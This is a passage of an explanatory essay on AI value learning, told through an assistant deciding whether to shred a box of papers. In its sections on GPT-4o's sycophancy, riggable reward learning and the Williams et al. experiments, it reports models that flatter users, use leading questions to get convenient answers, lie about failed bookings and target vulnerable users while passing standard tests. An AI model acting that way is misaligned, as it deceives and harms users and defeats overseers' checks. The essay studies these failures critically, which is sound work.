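| Read a sheet and return it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shred a sheet | No | No | Yes | No |

Reading passes the physical test even though it does lasting harm under P, and shredding fails it even though it does no harm under T or P. The assistant should therefore treat a trial as reversible only if the assistant could undo any harm the trial would do under every value model it hasn't ruled out. Moving the sealed box meets this standard, so the assistant can try it alone. It should ask the owner before reading or shredding even one sheet.

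## What happens if every model under test is wrong?

Suppose the papers in the box belong to the owner's sister, who left them in the spare room when she moved abroad but still wants them. The assistant has never considered this possibility. It asks whether the owner still needs the papers (E1), the owner answers, "No, I don't need them," and the assistant shreds them. The owner neither lied nor forgot anything, and the assistant applied Bayes' rule correctly. The answer ruled out R (the owner's records), and shredding is best under both remaining models, T (clutter) and P (private).

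A set of models is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true one. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because the rule always divides a total probability of 1 among the models in the set. When the answer eliminated R, R's probability went to T and P, although both were false.

The assistant could instead reserve some probability for "none of these". Let u be that probability after the owner's answer, and suppose that shredding would then cost 100. The expected utility of shredding is

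(1 − u) × 10 − u × 100 = 10 − 110u

which is better than leaving the box alone only if u is below 1/11, or about 9%.

It is hard to estimate u because Bayes' rule requires the probability of a "no" under "none of these", and a model that nobody has described makes no predictions. If the papers are the sister's, a "no" is certain, whereas the three listed models together gave it a probability of only 70%. A "no" therefore makes it more likely that the papers are hers, and a prior of 6.5% is enough to raise u to 1/11. If the unknown possibilities would produce a "no" only half the time, the prior could be as high as 12% before shredding became a mistake. The loss of 100 is also a guess. Given that figure, the assistant can calculate the threshold exactly, but it still has to judge whether u is above it.

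### When chosen questions do worse than random ones

Choosing questions carefully normally saves effort, but if the models are wrong, it can leave a learner with worse predictions than random questions would, an effect known as active learning bias. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sabina Sloman and three colleagues looked for it by simulating people who accepted or declined 200 gambles, each with some chance of a gain and otherwise a loss. A learner that assumed expected utility theory asked 100 questions, chosen either at random or by expected information gain, and then predicted the responses to all 200 gambles.

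When the simulated people followed expected utility, both learners eventually predicted about as well as possible, and the one that chose its questions got there sooner. The researchers then switched to people who followed cumulative prospect theory, with settings that no version of expected utility could reproduce. Over 1,000 simulations, the learner that chose its questions made systematically worse predictions than the one whose questions were random.

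The paper explains the mechanism with a simpler case, in which a learner fits a straight line to a curve. The most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends of the range. Suppose the curve is y = x² for x between 0 and 1. Measurements spread evenly over the range give the line y = x − 1/6, which has an average squared error of 1/180. Measurements at the two ends give the line y = x, which has an average squared error of 1/30, six times as large. More measurements at the ends won't help. The learner also never measures the middle of the range, where the data would show that the curve lies below its line. A learner that allowed for curves would have measured there too.

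Sloman and her colleagues found that the bias grew as the assumed model moved further from the truth. In the curve-fitting tests, the learner chose the same lopsided set of measurements however strong the curve was, because the best places to measure a line don't depend on the results. Those measurements caused more bias when the curve was stronger. The pattern also appeared with gambles, though less clearly.

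Assuming more noise than there really is reduces the bias. In the curve-fitting tests, a tenfold increase removed it. To check whether the extra noise had led the learner to choose better questions, the researchers kept the old questions and changed only the noise. The bias fell by nearly as much, so assuming more noise helps almost entirely by changing what the learner concludes from the answers. In the example above, the line would stay about where it was, but the learner would put a wide margin around it, and the true value in the middle would no longer look impossible. The learner's best guess would be no more accurate, but its lower confidence would still be useful to an assistant deciding whether to use a shredder.

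Allowing for more noise in the answers slows learning. In the exponential answer model, more noise corresponds to a lower β. Suppose two value models disagree about which of two options is better, each by a reward of 1. With β at 2.2, each choice shifts the odds between the models by a factor of 9, so four choices that favor the same model are enough to move even odds past 1,000 to 1. With β at 0.5, it takes fourteen.

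Even when the right model is included, an agent can go wrong if its prior over that model's details is wrong. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated experimenters whose prior didn't match the people they were testing. Adaptive questions still worked better than other methods when the experimenters already knew the right model and only wanted to measure a trait, such as someone's ability level. But when they wanted to know which model was right, a bad prior could favour the wrong one, and adaptive questions made this worse.

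The two tasks differ because a theory's prediction is an average over the detailed versions of it that the experimenter considers likely. Suppose the assistant puts the papers in a sealed bag for a month to see whether the owner looks for them. It assumes that an owner who needs records has a 90% chance of looking in that time, but the true chance is 8%. With P left aside, R starts at one third. If nobody opens the bag, the assistant lowers R to 4.8% and shreds the papers. With the correct 8%, R would have fallen only to 32%. The mistaken 90% also makes the bag look like an excellent experiment, so an assistant that picks the test it expects to be most informative will tend to pick this one.

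### Six models of impatience

An experiment that separates rival models well can also show that none of them is good enough. The clearest example comes from research on temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. The most widely used model is hyperbolic:

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per year, $100 in a year is worth $50 now, so the person would rather have $60 today. If both payments move four years into the future, the $60 is worth $12 and the $100 is worth $16.70, so the person switches. An exponential model, in which value shrinks by the same percentage every year, can also make $100 in a year worth $50 now. But it never predicts a switch, because the extra four years shrink both payments by the same factor. A question about today's $60 can't separate the two models, while the pair of questions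 can.

Researchers have proposed many other formulas and haven't agreed on one. Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive experiment, described in *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting* (2016), that chose questions to discriminate between six popular models. They first tested the method in simulation against several fixed questionnaires, then used it with people. In a workshop summary with the same title, Cavagnaro reports that the results did not support any single model, and that each of the six failed in some way to describe the full range of behaviour across participants.

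This finding concerns the population, so one of the six models may still describe a particular person well. The adaptive experiment helped because it concentrated on questions where the models disagree, and its results were precise enough to identify properties that a general model of discounting must have. Questions to which all six predict the same answer would have given no reason to doubt any of them. But the researchers still had to look for the failure, because a program that only reported the most probable of the six for each participant would always have selected one, even if none fit well.

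Consistent results don't show that a model is right either. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) used adaptive questions to measure impatience in college students, patients with a substance use disorder and online workers. When the same people were tested again, the two sets of measurements had a reliability of at least 0.95 in every group. The method gives nearly the same number twice, but a wrong model can do that too, just as the learner that measures only the ends of the curve will draw the same wrong line every time.

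One response is to use a model that assumes less about how value changes with delay. Myung, a psychologist who worked on both of these discounting studies, points out that most models assume value falls as the delay grows, and that many can't describe everything participants do. He proposes combining adaptive questions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve of almost any shape. The curve follows people's choices, but it doesn't give researchers a single interpretable number such as k.

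### A limit that more behaviour can't remove

Better formulas can repair all the failures so far. The result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the first section introduced applies even to an agent that already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so that no experiment on behaviour could teach it anything more. Their argument that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help goes as follows:

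1. For any reward function, some planner (the procedure that turns values into actions) would produce the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone rules none out.
2. Suppose the agent prefers the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce. Running the planner on the reward function gives back the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
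3. Some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible.
4. A sensible explanation contains a great deal of extra information about which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.
5. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations over the sensible one.

Step 3 relies on three constructions. The last column applies them to an owner who shreds old bank statements and once shredded a passport by accident.

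| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to shred the passport |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |

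Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate step 4 with anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of a person has to include how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects that person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants differed on which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

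Steps 2 and 3 are proven, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Step 4 is a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a "sensible" explanation, and anyone who had one would have nearly solved the problem. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The result still holds if the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but not others that divide the absurdity more evenly between the two. Even if step 4 is false, simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

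If an agent makes no assumptions, then whatever it does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) describes the problem in terms of entropy. The reward function and planner together contain strictly more information than the behaviour does, and observing more behaviour can't supply the missing information. Ordinary confounded data are less of a problem, because a new situation can separate the models.

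### Normative assumptions

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share the kind of normative assumptions that a value learner needs. They hope that a few of these assumptions will be enough for an agent to learn the rest from data.

The most common candidate is the exponential answer model. It is too strong, because it treats errors as random and many human errors are systematic. Under this model, an owner who puts off a dreaded tax return every week for a year would seem not to want to file it. A preference for simpler models is too weak on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt at something in between. It starts from random errors, then adjusts a flexible planner to fit the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational.

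They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet instead of giving up. She may want his money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she takes his confidence as a sign that he has those two cards and calls if she thinks her chance of winning is below 50%. She makes the same choice either way, but an observer who could read her decision procedure would know which motive she had.

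That requires knowing what each part of the procedure stands for, which is hard for a computer program and much harder for a brain. An experimenter could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she still calls with the winning hand, she presumably wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work for a human observer, but only because the observer already assumes a great deal, including that Alice isn't trying to lose what she wants.

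The theorem still applies if the agent asks Alice what she values, because speaking is also behaviour. The planner that turns her values into bets also turns them into statements, and in the reversed account she sincerely reports the opposite of what she wants. The agent also can't treat people's judgments of their own values as final. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgments can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

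But asking requires an assumption that is easier to accept. To learn from the owner's "no", the assistant only has to assume that people usually know whether they need a box of papers and usually say so. To learn the same thing by watching the owner walk past the box for a year, it would need a theory of habit, forgetfulness and procrastination. The assumption behind asking becomes less safe as the questions move away from concrete, familiar matters. Few people would know how much privacy they would give up for convenience, and a wrong answer would be hard to recognise.

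### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can check its models by comparing their predictions with what happens, instead of only comparing the models with one another. Suppose the assistant predicted the owner's answers to 20 questions, each with 90% confidence, and got 12 right. If its models were sound and the errors independent, it would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 2,400 times. The most likely explanation is that its value models or its answer model are wrong, and it should stop relying on them for any action it can't undo.

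Such checks need a series of predictions, so they are little help with a single decision. The assistant expected the owner's "no", so no test of fit would have flagged it. A check of fit also can't rule out the absurd explanations in the table above, since all three fit the person's behaviour perfectly.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* recommends testing statistically for misspecification where possible, and otherwise assuming more noise or asking some exploratory questions. A simple way to explore is to ask random questions. In the example of the curve, a learner that takes half its measurements at random places and half at the ends gets the line y = x − 1/12. Its average squared error is 2.25 times the minimum instead of six times. The learner can also see from the random measurements that the curve sags in the middle, so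 a straight line is wrong. However, a value learner should choose randomly only among questions that are safe to ask, because a randomly chosen experiment on the box might be to read it.

An open question can uncover possibilities that no listed model includes, but the usual ways of choosing questions undervalue it. For example, T, R and P all predict the answer "mine" to the question "Whose papers are these?" An assistant that considers only those three models will therefore give the question an expected information gain of 0 and a value of 0, and never ask it.

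Reserving some probability for "none of these" changes this. Suppose u is 5% after the owner's "no". Shredding is worth 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, and u is below the threshold of 1/11, so the assistant may shred. But it could first ask, "Is there any reason I shouldn't get rid of these?" If the owner would mention the sister, or any other problem, the assistant will shred only when it is safe, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Deducting the usual 1 for a question leaves 8.5. While u is below 1/11, the question adds 100u before that deduction, so it is worth asking once u exceeds 1%. The assistant can work this out without thinking of the sister, as long as it admits a small chance that it has missed something.

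### Generating new models

An agent that suspects its models are wrong still needs a better one. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, published in October 2026, present a method in which a language model supplies new candidates and a separate numerical program tests them. The task is to find the formula that governs some system, such as the rate of a chemical reaction:

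1. The language model looks at a few measurements and proposes several formulas, each with unknown constants.
2. The program estimates the constants and calculates each formula's evidence, which is how probable it made the measurements, averaged over the constants that seemed plausible beforehand.
3. The program picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain about the formulas and their constants together.
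4. After the result, the language model receives the updated probabilities and the errors that each formula still makes. If a straight line leaves errors that follow a curve, for example, it may propose a curved formula.
5. The program tests the new proposals, keeps the formulas with the most evidence and returns to step 3.

Yuh and colleagues tested the method on four collections of simulated problems, covering enzymes, ecological and statistical processes, the motion of objects, and invented laws of physics. On all four, its final prediction error was lower than that of a language model that predicted results directly and those of several other automated scientists. It also recovered the exact formula more often than the main rival. In one run, all the initial candidates were wrong. The correct formula, 1 − e^(−kx), appeared among the proposals after nine measurements and ranked first.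 It later lost first place for a while, but it stayed on the list and ranked first again.

The researchers also tested how much the division of labour mattered. They gave every method the same 20 measurements and the same 12 formulas, one of which was correct.

| Method | Prediction error, relative to the first row | Correct formula chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Language model predicts directly | 1.00 | – |
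| Language model chooses a formula and its constants | 0.61 | 79% |
| Language model chooses a formula, program estimates the constants | 0.37 | 79% |
| Program chooses the formula and estimates the constants | 0.21 | 85% |

The program did not always choose better than the language model, which picked the correct formula more often on two of the four collections. In tests on two collections, the method did worst without feedback, when the language model received neither the probabilities nor the remaining errors.

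All of these problems were simulations with a fixed law to find, and none involved human participants. The probabilities are relative to the formulas on the current list, so a false formula can still have a high probability until a better one is added. The method also depends on the language model proposing the right kind of formula.

In the box example, proposing new hypotheses would be easier than deciding how probable each one is. A language model could draw on what people usually keep in spare rooms to suggest that the papers belong to a relative, a former tenant or an employer. Yuh and colleagues give every formula on the list the same prior. If the assistant did this with T, R, P and the sister hypothesis, a "no" would leave the sister hypothesis with a probability of one third, and the assistant wouldn't shred anything until it had asked whose papers they were. But equal priors would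 also let a language model block every action by generating enough reasons against it, much as an unlimited set of pessimistic models would.

Two other systems have used this approach on human behaviour. *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose theories and test them on people through online surveys. The system quickly and reliably recovered known theories from artificial data. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, which produced a new theory of how people choose between options with several features. According to this theory, people become less sensitive to a feature as its value rises, so an improvement from good to excellent influences their choices less than one from poor to fair. The researchers then preregistered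 the theory's distinctive predictions and confirmed them with new participants.

That is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, and it suggests that software can find models of human choice that researchers had missed. But predicting what people choose doesn't establish what they value. The people AutoCog's theory describes may care less about each further improvement, or they may care just as much but fail to notice it. An assistant should respect the pattern in the first case and help correct for it in the second. Both accounts predict the same choices, so the assistant would again need an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

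## Can the answers be trusted when the asking affects them?

The assistant's best plan so far has been to ask whether the owner still needs the papers (E1) and to shred them after a "no". People often answer such questions without looking up. Let e be the probability that an owner who does need the records (R) says "no" offhand, and assume that owners with clutter (T) or private papers (P) always say "no". Weighted by how likely each model is to produce that answer, the utilities of shredding add up to

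0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 × e × 100 = 7 − 30e

Dividing this by the probability of a "no" would give the expected utility after that answer, but wouldn't change its sign. Leaving the box alone is worth 0, and the same sum for filing is −4.8 + 3e, which is always negative. Shredding is best only if 7 − 30e is above 0, so e must be below 7/30, or about 23%. At that error rate, R still has a probability of 1 in 11 after a "no", and the expected loss from shredding the records equals the expected benefit of a tidy room. If losing the records scored −10,000 instead of −100, the limit on e would be about 0.23%.

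The question keeps some value above the limit because filing the papers is still the best response to a "yes". Before subtracting its cost of 1, the question is worth 10 − 33e below the limit and 3 − 3e above it, so it is worth asking until e reaches two thirds. Careless "yes" answers do less harm. If owners under T and P say "yes" with probability f, and those under R always do, filing remains the best response until f exceeds 62.5%. The assistant should therefore give priority to double-checking a "no".

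The assistant could estimate e by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, such as whether the owner needs a passport for next month's trip. If e were 7/30, twelve correct answers in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so that run would be good evidence that e is lower. But twelve questions cost 12, and a perfect answer about the box is worth only 10, so the check makes sense only if the assistant has many similar decisions ahead.

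Asking a second question after each "no" usually takes less effort. Suppose e is 30%, too high to justify shredding after one answer. The assistant could follow a "no" with "I'm going to shred these tonight, is that all right?" If the owner's slips are independent, the sum for shredding after two noes is 7 − 30 × 0.09 = 4.3. The two-question plan has a net value of about 5.2, compared with 1.1 for a single question, and it raises the limit on e to 48%.

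However, the second question catches only slips, not forgetting. If a quarter of the owners who need the records have forgotten about them, that alone exceeds the limit for shredding. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list four other reasons why feedback goes wrong. People like to hear that they are right, they rate a response before its harmful effects appear, they can't see everything the system did, and some deliberately reward bad behaviour. None of these errors averages out over many answers.

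### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Questions take up people's time, so developers also use signals that people give anyway. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, and in April 2025 OpenAI used these clicks as an additional reward signal when it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

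The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing feedback and usage, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, citing concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky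 behaviour. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version while they were using it. A helpful model and a flattering one can both pass such a test, so it could do little to tell them apart, however many users took part. Training on the same signal is worse. If users give a thumbs-up to 80% of helpful answers and 85% of flattering ones, a model that learns only from those clicks will learn to flatter, and it will learn this more reliably with more clicks.

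Other studies suggest that people do reward agreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 participants talked to assistants with assigned opinions and found those that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that might lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that weren't their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Even the most common of these problems was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

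The best safeguard is a second measurement that a flattering model would fail. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give long-term satisfaction more weight, and let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics are good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes constraining preference training so that the model becomes no more sycophantic than it was before, while staying as close as possible to the policy that ordinary preference training would produce.

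These remedies work only for faults that somebody has thought to measure, and waiting for a later rating doesn't always help. In Sharma and colleagues' data, some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had taken up false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs, so a later survey might have counted them as satisfied. Telling a model not to flatter can also backfire. In *SWAY* (2026), such an instruction made a Llama model agree with users more, and made two Claude models disagree with them more often.

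### When the learner gains by steering the answer

Ray and colleagues checked whether participants in their gambling experiments gave false answers to get more lucrative questions. The learner can also have an incentive to ask in a way that produces a convenient answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

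Suppose the assistant treats whatever the owner says as correct by definition. It scores 10 for shredding papers the owner says are unneeded and 4 for filing records, because filing takes time. A neutral question gets a "no" from 70% of owners, so the average score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The assistant could instead ask, "You don't need these old things any more, do you?" Suppose five in six owners who need their records agree without thinking, which raises the share of noes to 95%. The average score rises to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7, so the assistant prefers the leading question. It then shreds records that a quarter of all owners need. With a score of −100 for each of those mistakes, its true average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 + 0.05 × 4 = −17.8.

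Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change which reward function it learns on average. They call a process uninfluenceable if the agent only discovers facts that its actions don't determine:

P(reward function | history) = sum over worlds of P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

Here the history is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's actions affect what it learns about the world, but not which reward function is correct in that world.

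An assistant that uses Bayes' rule can meet this standard. It treats the owner's need for the records as a fact settled before it spoke, and the answer as evidence about that need. The leading question has an e of 5/6, far above 23%, so a "no" wouldn't justify shredding, and the assistant would have no reason to ask it that way. But the assistant's model of the answers has to include the effect of the wording. If it assumes that people answer leading questions as accurately as neutral ones, it will shred the records anyway.

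Uninfluenceable processes are never riggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues give an example from chess. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play, and the agent earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. With either rule, the agent has an even chance of wanting White to win, so the reversal doesn't change the reward function on average. The agent still reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

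Their main example is a child choosing between two careers. Being a banker is worth 10 if that is the right career for the child, and being a doctor is worth 1 if that is the right one. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the reward function. The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

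Armstrong and colleagues simulated this choice on a small grid, where the agent walks to a parent to ask and loses 0.1 reward for each move. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent initially assigns equal probability to each career being right, then adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own count | True score | Score with the remedy |
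|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows what she will say | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoids asking because the answer would oblige it to become a doctor. This goes against the rule that free information can't hurt, which holds only if the agent's choices don't change the facts it would be asking about.

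The remedy is to define the correct reward function by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. In the simulation, the default was to go straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an agent whose goal is whatever somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the message would have been otherwise.

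The remedy slightly lowers the agent's score in the third row, from a nominal 5.2 to 5.0, because the mother is farther away. More importantly, the designers have to decide in advance whose answer counts and what "asking" means. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. For the box, the designers could choose the answer that the owner would have given to a neutral question, with time to think, before the assistant arrived. The assistant can never observe that answer directly, and if the designers chose badly, an owner who objects later can't easily overrule them.

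### When the interaction changes what people want

An uninfluenceable process needs a fact that the agent can't alter, but a conversation, or even just having to choose, may change what the owner wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research going back to a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm on how a decision changes the appeal of the options. Later researchers questioned the standard method because a choice also reveals preferences that the first ratings measured poorly, so some of the apparent change may not be real.

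In reinforcement learning, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent such changes by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can alter. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would rate the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If each moment counts as Bob rates it at the time, the total over H rounds is

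−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Over two rounds, the system does equally well whether or not it converts Bob, and over any longer period it does best by converting him. Bob really is satisfied afterward, so his feedback won't reveal a problem.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence was legitimate, because they would be the same if the system had persuaded Bob to take up a sport he dreaded at first and came to love. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The table shows how five of them apply to Bob's case.

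| Whose judgment counts | What the system does in Bob's case | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has three or more rounds | Rewards changes that make people easier to satisfy |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even in a single round | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep an existing believer believing | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
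| Bob's at each moment, looking only one round ahead | Leaves him alone, because the first exposure scores −100 | Still chooses influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Every Bob he might become, compared with doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing else |

The last row describes the safeguard that Carroll and colleagues propose. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that could result rates it at least as highly as inaction. The agent then picks an acceptable policy for which no other acceptable policy is rated higher by one version and lower by none. Suppose the box contains old letters that the owner would hate to lose now but would be glad to lose after a month of hints about tidiness. The rule forbids the hints and the shredding because today's owner objects. It allows the assistant to scan the letters if both versions of the owner would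 welcome copies. If there are enough possible versions of the person, though, at least one will object to almost any policy, which is also a problem with a very wide set of priors.

### Training on feedback that users can be led to give

Systems can learn to influence people even if nobody intends it. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, to earn good ratings from simulated users. They collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the model to respond more like the first and less like the second, and repeated this several times. The conversations covered four kinds of task:

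- **Therapy.** A user wants to do something harmful and gives good ratings for encouragement.
- **Bookings.** A tool fails, but the user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it.
- **Advice.** A user is undecided about trying something harmful, then rates the conversation well if the experience was pleasant.
- **Politics.** A user reveals an opinion and prefers agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful actions and endorsed extreme political opinions.

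In the therapy task, the researchers then made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with the rest. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored no differently from the original.

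Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on the standard tests. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

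The users were programs, some with unrealistic preferences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that tests on real people would be costly and might be unethical. The experiment shows a model exploiting tendencies its users already had, not permanently changing their values. It is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find such tendencies when they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

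Newer work measures changes in real people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Among the 944 participants in the final sample, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had first chosen a human.

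Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which they asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned personal topics to some, non-personal topics to others, and let the rest talk about anything. Over the month, participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

These participants may have learned something true about an option they had underrated. After the short conversations, people who had talked to the AI rated its emotional support more highly than they had expected to, and people who had wanted a human got less support from the stranger than they had hoped for. Alternatively, easy conversations with a machine may have made them less willing to put effort into human ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an effect of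 this kind. An agent should respect a preference that comes from better information and be wary of one that it has produced by habit or flattery, but it can't always tell the two apart from behaviour alone.

A developer can check whether a system is changing what its users want by randomly assigning some people to use it and comparing them with similar people who don't. An assistant that works for one owner has no comparison group, but it could record what the owner wanted at the start and ask about any large change before acting on it. The owner could then object, but would be answering after their preferences had already changed.

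### Consent as a cost

Researchers from the University of Zurich experimented on people without their knowledge. For four months, according to The Decoder, AI accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts wrote 1,783 comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). iAfrica reports that the AI's instructions included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

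According to a draft of the results, people marked their view as changed three to six times as often in response to AI comments as to human ones. The researchers did not get people's consent, arguing that asking beforehand was impractical and that the importance of the topic justified breaking the forum's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned them the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not binding. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

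A value learner could do the same on a small scale, for example by secretly leaving the box next to the recycling bin to see what the owner does. The earlier calculations count the owner's time and the harm of reading private papers, but not the harm of being a subject without knowing it. Some of that harm appears in later answers. Suppose the owner discovers the test and stops taking the assistant's questions seriously, so that e rises from 10% to 25%. The value of a question like E1 then falls from 6.7 to 2.25. Over 20 similar questions, the loss is 89, far more than any one answer about the box is worth. But counting only these losses would make a secret test acceptable whenever the owner was unlikely to find out. An owner may object to secret tests as such, so the assistant should run them only with consent.

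Consent can make an experiment less informative, because people who know they are being tested may behave differently. Shi and colleagues told participants whether they would be talking to an AI or a human and still found a large effect, so studies of influence don't always need deception. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich experiment but defend open experiments that serve the public.

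If telling the owner about a particular test in advance would spoil it, the assistant could ask for general permission to run small, harmless tests and explain each one afterwards. It would have to word the request neutrally, since it benefits from a "yes". The owner also has to imagine the tests before agreeing to them, and people can misjudge hypothetical cases. An owner who agrees to "small tests" may be thinking of rearranged bookshelves, so the assistant should ask again before it tries anything with the letters. The owner also can't consent for the people who wrote the letters.

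## Would a capable agent run such experiments unprompted?

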